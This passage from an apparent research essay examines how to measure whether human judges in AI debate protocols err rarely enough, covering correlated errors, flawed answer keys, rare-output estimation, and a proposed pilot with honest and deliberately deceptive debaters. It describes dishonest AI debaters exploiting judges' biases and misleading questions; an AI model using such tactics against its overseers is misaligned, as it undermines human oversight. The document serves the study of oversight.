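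Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about computer programs. Suppose a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has run perfectly for a thousand hours in testing. To conclude that it meets the requirement, testers must have believed before the test that it had nearly an even chance of lasting a million hours. If they started with no particular belief, a perfect run of any length gives only an even chance of another run as long. By the same reasoning, judges who have answered 30,000 questions perfectly would have about a 50% chance of answering the next 30,000 perfectly.

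Past successes with the same method of selecting and training judges could justify a stronger prior, but many would be needed. If all ten of the first ten groups met the standard, the chance that the next group does is 11/12, by a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for software teams. Someone would also need to have established that the first ten groups met it.

### Judgments that aren't independent

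All of these calculations treat each judgment as a separate piece of information. But some judges are more careless than others, so one person's errors tend to come together. The correction is the same as for correlated pieces of evidence. If each judge answers m questions and ρ is the correlation between errors by the same judge, the effective number of judgments is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 100 judges, 300 questions each and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 15.95, so the 30,000 judgments are equivalent to about 1,900 independent judgments. If the judges make no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate of 0.16% instead of 0.01%.

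To see why the loss is so large, suppose a few careless judges are wrong 5% of the time and the others are never wrong. This produces a correlation of about 0.05. Over 300 questions, a careless judge will almost certainly make an error, so if none of the 100 judges makes one, we can conclude that none of them is careless. By the rule of three, up to 3% of all possible judges could still be careless, which would make the average error rate 3% of 5%, or 0.15%.

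This example is close to the worst case. If judges' error rates varied smoothly, following a beta distribution with the same correlation, the perfect score would provide as much evidence as about 5,400 independent judgments. The example also assumes a value for the correlation, which experimenters would have to estimate from judges who do make errors.

With ρ = 0.05, each judge provides at most as much information as 20 independent judgments. Matching 120,000 independent judgments would take about 6,400 judges with 300 questions each, or 1.9 million judgments in total. With 20 questions each, it would take about 11,700 judges but only 234,000 judgments. So recruiting more judges is usually better than asking each one more questions, unless training them is expensive.

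Putting the same questions to several judges adds a second correlation, because a confusing question can mislead many of them. If J judges all answer the same m questions, and errors on the same question have a correlation of τ, the divisor becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ + (J − 1)τ.

If τ is also 0.05, the 30,000 judgments count as only about 1,400 independent ones. A test with 300 different questions can also show only that any questions that fool everyone make up less than about 1% of the total, however many judges take part.

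Reports on AI systems can cause the same confusion. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how AI developers report results at or near zero, including one from repeated runs on a single task, and points out that these runs can't simply replace independent trials. Anyone reporting that 100 judges made no errors in 30,000 judgments should therefore also say how many different questions the judges answered.

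### Errors in the answer key

An experimenter counts an error whenever a judge disagrees with the answer key, but the key can be wrong too. If it is wrong on one question in 1,000, a perfect judge will seem to make about 120 errors in 120,000 answers. For yes-or-no questions, if the key is wrong on a share κ of questions and its errors are independent of the judge's, the rate of disagreement is

p + κ − 2pκ.

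With κ = 0.001, a perfect judge disagrees with the key 0.1% of the time, and a judge at the limit of one error in 40,000 disagrees 0.1025% of the time. Telling them apart would take about ten million judgments, and the experimenter would also have to know κ almost exactly.

Experts could recheck 120 disputed answers in a few days and correct the key where it is wrong, which would help a great deal. But they would not recheck answers on which the judge and the key agree, and some of those may also be wrong. If the people who wrote the key share a misconception with the judges that affects one question in 10,000, the test can record no errors, no matter how many judgments it includes, while the true error rate is four times the limit.

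If the question is what a function returns, an experimenter can avoid this problem by running it. But the answer key for whether a study's method is sound will usually be other people's opinions. A test can't detect the mistakes those people share with the judges, so it can't show that the judges' error rate is lower than the rate of shared mistakes.

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as an error. Kaur points out that in tests for harmful AI outputs, a stricter scoring rule that flags borderline cases gives a higher rate of harmful outputs for the same system. If a judge accepts the claim "the function returns nothing" about a function that returns an empty list, one scorer may call that an error and another may not. When errors are as rare as one in 40,000, a few such cases would decide the result.

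AI models can do some of the checking. Li, Hays and their co-authors extend their method to use an automatic labeller for most outputs, but the method still needs correct labels for some of them.

### Replacing accuracy with votes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the limit of ε/(4n) for convenience. They explain that an accuracy of two thirds would be enough if the debate took majority votes and used more evidence, by a factor proportional to log(n/ε). This factor increases slowly with the length of the question.

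If each answer is right with probability 2/3, independently of the others, the majority of 141 answers is wrong less than once in 40,000 votes. This requires a lot of work from the debaters, because each answer has to concern a different piece of evidence. But the experimenter needs far fewer judgments than it would take to measure such a rare error directly. If judges are right 80% of the time, about 70 independent judgments will usually be enough to show that their average accuracy is above two thirds.

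The condition must hold for every piece of evidence, so an average above two thirds isn't enough. Suppose judges are right two thirds of the time on most questions, but one question in 1,000 is so misleading that only 10% of judges get it right, whichever piece of evidence they see. A single vote is wrong 33% of the time. The error rate falls to 12% with 11 votes and to about 0.1% with 141. Adding more votes leaves it there, at 40 times the limit, because nearly every remaining error comes from the misleading questions.

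Voting can reach the limit only if fewer than one in 40,000 questions is misleading. By the rule of three, showing this takes at least 120,000 different questions, none of them misleading. Voting lowers the accuracy required of each judge from 99.9975% to 67%, but the experimenter still needs as many questions as before.

### The same argument about software

Engineers ran into these difficulties decades ago when they tried to show that aircraft software would almost never fail. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years for one.

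Some engineers hoped to avoid such tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output. If three versions each independently fail on one input in a million, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

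Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the teams never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Applied to judges, let θ be the share of people who would get a given question wrong. The chance that two randomly chosen judges both get it wrong, averaged over questions, is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If judges err on 1% of questions and all questions are equally hard, two judges are both wrong 0.01% of the time. If instead all the errors fall on 2% of the questions, and half the judges get each of those wrong, two judges are both wrong 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times as often.

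An experiment can show that independence fails badly, as Knight and Leveson's did, but Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates where it would be useful. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures happen once in ten million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

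The error limit for judges in debate is easier to test than the one for aircraft software. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs per second, so to meet the requirement it can fail on only about three inputs in 10¹⁵. Prover-estimator debate uses one human answer per debate, and a large test could check a limit of one error in 40,000. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure very low failure rates in systems that receive few inputs, if each test is quick, but human judgments aren't very quick. The limit is also strict by the standards of the time. Littlewood and Strigini report a British guideline that nobody should assume safety-critical software in nuclear plants fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, and the limit for judges is a quarter of that rate.

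Correcting errors as they turn up has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe the testing of a command and control system in which engineers fixed faults after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, because common faults show up early and leave the rare ones to be found. Training judges on the mistakes they make in tests would probably follow the same pattern. Each correction can also introduce new errors, so a careful experimenter would have to start counting judgments again after each round of training.

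### Searching for errors instead of waiting for them

An AI system could search for questions that judges get wrong, which would find weaknesses much faster than asking random questions. But finding errors this way doesn't show how common they are, and failing to find any may only show that the search was poor. By Kaur's measure, the value of a failed search depends on how much more often the search succeeds against unacceptable groups of judges than against acceptable ones. If it would find an error in 90% of unacceptable groups and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed search multiplies the odds that a group is acceptable by nine. A random test would need about 4,400 answers without an error to provide as much evidence that the error rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If the search would succeed 90% of the time against either kind of group, its failure doesn't help tell them apart. Experimenters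 would therefore have to measure the search's success rates on groups of judges whose weaknesses they already know.

Importance sampling searches for errors while still estimating how often they occur. The experimenter draws more questions from where errors are likely, then weights each error by the question's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to measure how often language models give harmful answers. They sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

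That calculation needs the probability of each answer under both versions of the model, and a human judge has no unsafe version with known probabilities. An experimenter could instead apply the method to the questions, if a program generates them with known probabilities. Suppose 1% of questions look tricky, and judges answer 3,000 of those without an error. This puts the error rate on tricky questions at no more than 0.1%, which adds at most 0.00001 to the overall rate. To keep the total below 0.000025, the error rate on the other 99% must be below about 0.000015, and showing that takes almost 200,000 more judgments. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding two such limits is a little too cautious. The method saves work only if the experimenter already has good reason to believe that ordinary-looking questions are safe.

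An estimate of zero can also be misleading. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling over inputs often finds none that trigger the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling did better than extrapolating from a model's internal activity, and that both did better than plain random sampling. The extrapolation method has no equivalent for human judges.

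In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability p that each query produces a bad output, even when p is tiny, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to predict the score of the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

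For judges, p would be the share of people who get a question wrong. Suppose one question in 100 fools at least 5% of judges, and one in 1,000 fools at least 15%. A line through these two points predicts that one question in 40,000 fools at least 40% of judges, and that one in about 160,000 fools a majority. An experimenter needs the last figure to estimate the floor on voting, and could get it without finding a question that fools a majority.

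The method requires many judgments when people supply the answers. Measuring the share of wrong answers on 1,000 questions with 100 judges each takes 100,000 judgments, nearly as many as the rule of three requires. Even then, 100 judges per question are too few to distinguish a question that one person in 1,000 gets wrong from one that nobody gets wrong. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and only for queries of the same kind as those they had measured.

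The most serious difficulty is that the worst questions may not lie on the line. If judges apply Newton's laws to everything, the few ordinary questions they get wrong will be hard calculations. A line fitted to those errors would not predict that every judge would get questions about objects near the speed of light wrong.

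## Pilot studies that have been proposed, and a worked design

A pilot study with a few hundred judges can show whether judges badly fail an assumption, though it can't show that errors are as rare as one in 40,000. A bad failure would be reason enough to change a protocol before anyone trains an AI system with it. Researchers have been proposing such studies since 2019, but most of the experiments that followed recorded only who won the debate.

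### People in every role

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) proposed using people as both debaters and judges, because language models couldn't yet hold a debate worth judging. Research on the human side could then start without waiting for better AI.

The proposed pilot studies are meant to test whether, for a given judge and kind of question, the winning strategy is honest. If experimenters picked debaters at random, honesty might win only because nobody had learned to lie well. Debaters therefore have to practise against each other, and experimenters should keep the ones who win most. Even then, there might be a more persuasive lie that no one has found.

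Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. They thought a judge above some threshold of ability would see through their own biases once a debater pointed them out, but that debaters would learn to exploit the biases of a judge below it. They called this only an intuition, and didn't know which side of the threshold people are on.

Irving and Askell hoped that selection and training could help judges, as they had helped forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept their lead for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions for at least a year. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether "superjudges" exist, whether experimenters could recognize them without an answer key, and whether someone who judges well in one field also judges well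 in others.

Their own informal trials showed how easily such an experiment can go wrong. In one, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it to a judge who could see only one pixel from each of them. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. This exposes human liars because people are slow to invent details, but it might not expose an AI system. In another trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, a layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater never knew about the misunderstanding and so couldn't correct it. In a later debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side.

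Irving and Askell announced on OpenAI's website that the company was starting this research and hiring social scientists. Irving hired Beth Barnes, whose team ran the physics debates later that year.

### Newer proposals

In the research agenda for its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, AISI requested three kinds of debate experiments with people. Besides the tests of small perturbations, it asked for a trial of prover-estimator debate and an attempt to replicate the benefits of cross-examination. It warned that cross-examination needs careful design because nobody can copy a human debater. Experiments with AI debaters and human judges would avoid this problem.

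In another proposal, from 2025, judges would rate how true each subclaim is and how confident they are, then choose the winner. The experimenter would score the judges by calculating d′ from the truth ratings and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings. One of the debaters would be a model trained on data from more than 130 psychology experiments, in the hope that it would learn to exploit human biases. A third model, trained on the same data, would flag manipulative subclaims, which the software would hide or show with a warning.

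Scoring every subclaim would provide much of the information that final verdicts leave out. However, one debater in this proposal always argues truthfully, so a judge who identified that debater could rate all of their subclaims as true and get a high d′ without assessing any of them. Showing judges single subclaims from many different debates would prevent this. The proposer also acknowledged that the third model might miss manipulation or flag honest arguments.

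Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues set out a broader research programme in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026). The paper identifies five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased, context-dependent judgment, conflicting values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. The first, third and fifth affect debate judges most directly, even on purely factual questions. Their companion workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, asks what human feedback actually measures and sets aside time for participants to discuss which experiments would help most. The programme is for choosing experiments and doesn't yet specify one for debate.

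### Progress by December 2026

Funding for alignment research has become available, but there is little sign that it has gone to these experiments. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the Alignment Project's first grants in February 2026, chosen from more than 800 applications. The funded fields include cognitive science, but the three projects the announcement describes concern a safer design for AI systems, the economics of incentives, and more predictable training, and none tests debate judges. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, another grantee will study what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, which is closer but still doesn't test debate.

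UK AISI planned to open a second round in the summer. It later closed applications and said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

Irving left AISI and co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that works on the alignment of superintelligent AI. It started in May 2026 with $160 million, according to Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*. Its research includes debate theory and debate experiments, and it is investing heavily in automated research. Resolution announced no experiments with human judges in its founding statement, although Irving had called for more of them the year before.

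As of December 2026, there seem to be no trials of prover-estimator debate with human judges, no replications of cross-examination, and no results from the signal-detection proposal. Guan and Hou tested the prover-estimator protocol, but with an AI judge. Researchers have made more progress on Irving and Askell's question about teams, since the experiment on ten unfamiliar technologies tested both voting and discussion. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* describes a project on how people reach verdicts, with a plan to record the full dialogue, the evidence, and the judges' reasoning.

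### An illustrative design: one claim in four forms

The illustrative design below combines these proposals with the tests in earlier sections. Nobody has run it. The judges are people who can't program. Each claim they judge is that a small program calculates the right postage for every possible order, according to a one-page price list.

The answer key comes from running each program on every order. Half of the 200 programs are correct. Each of the others has a single fault in one of five steps, such as finding the postal zone, and the fault affects only one of five kinds of order, such as parcels going abroad.

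This gives two valid decompositions. The program is right if all five steps are right, and also if it charges correctly for all five kinds of order. If the program had two faults, one might cancel the other, and it would then fail the first rule despite charging the right prices. Both lists have five items, so a difference in results between them can't be due to their length.

Judges see each claim in one of four forms: whole, split by steps, split by kinds of order, or split by steps and reworded. Raters who aren't judges check beforehand that the rewording keeps the meaning. An honest and a dishonest debater each write up to 250 words about the whole claim, or up to 50 words about each of the five subclaims, so every form has the same total word limit. The software marks exact quotations from the code.

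Judges answer yes or no to each question and also give a probability. They know that half the programs have a fault, so before reading anything, a sensible judge would give the whole program a 50% chance of being right and each of the five steps a 90% chance. Multiplying the five step probabilities gives 59%, which doesn't match the 50% for the whole program. The experimenter should therefore ask how likely each step is to be right if the earlier ones are. The sensible answers are then about 90%, 89%, 88%, 86% and 83%, which multiply to 50%. The experimenter should measure calibration only on subclaims whose earlier steps are all right, because the question assumes that they are.

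Only one subclaim in ten is false, so judges may get used to accepting them. AISI has the same worry about people who audit AI systems, who have to stay alert for rare failures when almost everything they see is fine. The experimenter can check whether judges miss more false subclaims late in a session than early in it.

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, whereas the answers to the questions about postage programs are known. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that research on tasks that are hard to supervise will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people or AI systems do the research. A test with an answer key can't include such errors, because someone would have had to detect them to write the key. Irving and Askell argue that experimenters have to start where they can measure success and then move towards harder questions. They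 also hope that a debate format that beats another on easy questions will beat it on hard ones too, even if the absolute scores change.

That hope is plausible but needs testing. The comparisons between decompositions, wordings and repeats don't need an answer key, so the experimenter could also run them on unsolved research questions. If judges were much less consistent on those questions, that would be a reason not to rely on the results from the postage programs.

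### Keeping memory out of the repeats

Each judge sees 16 programs in one session and the same 16 two weeks later. Half of the programs keep the same form, and the rest change in one of four ways: between the whole claim and the steps, between the whole claim and the kinds of order, between the two decompositions, or between the two wordings. The four repeated forms and four changes make eight kinds of pair, and each judge gets two programs of each kind.

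With 200 judges, 16 see each program, two for each kind of pair. When the form changes within a pair, the two judges see the two forms in opposite orders. No judge sees a program more than twice, and judges get no feedback until they have finished both sessions.

The second session also includes four programs the judges haven't seen. If judges do better on the old programs than on the new ones, they have probably remembered something. At the end, the experimenter asks judges which programs they recognized and checks whether the results change when those are excluded. Judges may also improve with practice, but that affects both unchanged repeats and changed forms, so much of the effect cancels out when the two are compared.

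This gives 400 pairs of each kind. If a judge's verdicts on the same material vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the experiment would usually detect an inconsistency of about ten points between the two decompositions. Even if judges made 24,000 independent judgments of subclaims without a mistake, their error rate could still be one in 8,000.

Most of the judges would probably be crowd workers, who may rush or care less than the trained judges a developer would employ. Irving and Askell answer that debate is an engineering problem, so developers can train judges and drop those who do badly. The experimenter can test whether training helps by recruiting all the judges from the same pool and giving a randomly chosen half of them a day of practice, with feedback, on other programs. If the trained judges are no more consistent than the rest, there is less reason to expect training to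 fix a protocol that fails with crowd workers. Splitting the judges makes the test less sensitive, so within each half it would only detect inconsistencies of about 12 points or more.

The second session ends with a test of whether judges can check a combining rule. Judges see ten lists of the kinds of order and say whether each list is complete. Five of the lists omit one kind. For some of these, an opponent names the missing kind before the judge answers.

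### Letting the debaters choose

In the first part of the experiment, programs and forms are chosen at random. The second part uses 200 new programs, and each judge answers 60 leaf questions, each about a different program. The decomposition, wording and subclaim are chosen at random for a third of the questions, by the honest debater for another third, and by the dishonest debater for the rest. Both debaters then argue in 50 words each, as before.

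The dishonest debater earns a reward only if the judge answers the leaf question wrongly. Otherwise, it could defend a faulty program by choosing a step that works. The judge would correctly accept that step, and the experimenter would blame the judge for a wrong verdict on the program that was due to the choice of step.

The 100 judges are the best 50 from the first part and 50 chosen at random from the rest. If the best 50 do no better than the other 50 this time, their earlier scores were probably due to luck. The judges give 2,000 answers for each way of choosing questions. If they err on 5% of randomly chosen questions, this would usually be enough to detect a rise to about 7% when the dishonest debater chooses the questions, provided the answers are independent.

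Human debaters would be a weak substitute for future AI systems, especially as liars, since experts in a field may have practised only telling the truth about it. Irving and Askell worried most that this weakness would make an unsafe protocol look safe in an experiment. They thought a negative result might be easier to believe, because they expected the problem to get harder as AI improves. That seems right for this design, since a stronger debater could probably find any misleading question that volunteers find.

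AI models can now play both debaters, which reduces the problem. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that models' accuracy fell after a few turns of argument, while people can debate for hours. Newer models may do better, and this design needs only one short statement from each side. The debaters can also study the judges' answers from the first part, much as they would learn from verdicts in training.

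Buhl and colleagues suggest checking AI training by continuing to train one debater while the other stays fixed, to see whether the fixed one had been passing up better strategies. In the pilot, the experimenter would similarly give the dishonest debater more practice while the honest debater and the pool of judges stay the same. If the judges' error rate is still rising when the money runs out, the final measured rate is only a lower bound.

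### What would count against each assumption

| Assumption | Comparison | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer has a fixed probability | Share of judges saying yes to the same subclaims in the two sessions | A shift larger than sampling error and practice can explain |
| Leaf answers are true | Judges' answers and the results of running the program | A subclaim that most judges get wrong |
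| Verdicts don't depend on the decomposition | Steps and kinds of order, after subtracting noise | An inconsistency of ten points or more |
| Verdicts don't depend on the wording | Original and reworded steps, after subtracting noise | A shift large enough to change the verdict on many programs |
| People can check the combining rule | Complete and incomplete lists | Judges often accept incomplete lists, even after an opponent names what is missing |
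| Confidence matches accuracy | Stated probabilities and the share of subclaims that are true | Far fewer than 90% are true among those given 90% |
| Accuracy on sampled questions carries over to debates | Questions picked by chance and by the dishonest debater | A clearly higher error rate when the dishonest debater picks |

The experimenter should fix the thresholds before collecting any data. The ten points in the third row are only the smallest effect a study of this size can detect, and a much smaller effect could still make a fragile argument fail.

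Fewer than ten judges see each subclaim in a given wording, so some subclaims will look misleading by chance. The experimenter should put the subclaims with the highest error rates to 50 new judges before concluding that people share a misconception.

The study would take about 1,500 hours of judges' time, more than half of it for training. AISI also asks for small trials that improve the design of later experiments, and this study should start with a trial of perhaps 20 judges. If they find nearly every fault, or do no better than guessing, the programs need changing before the full study. The first problem arose in the New York University coding pilots, where the judges did too well.
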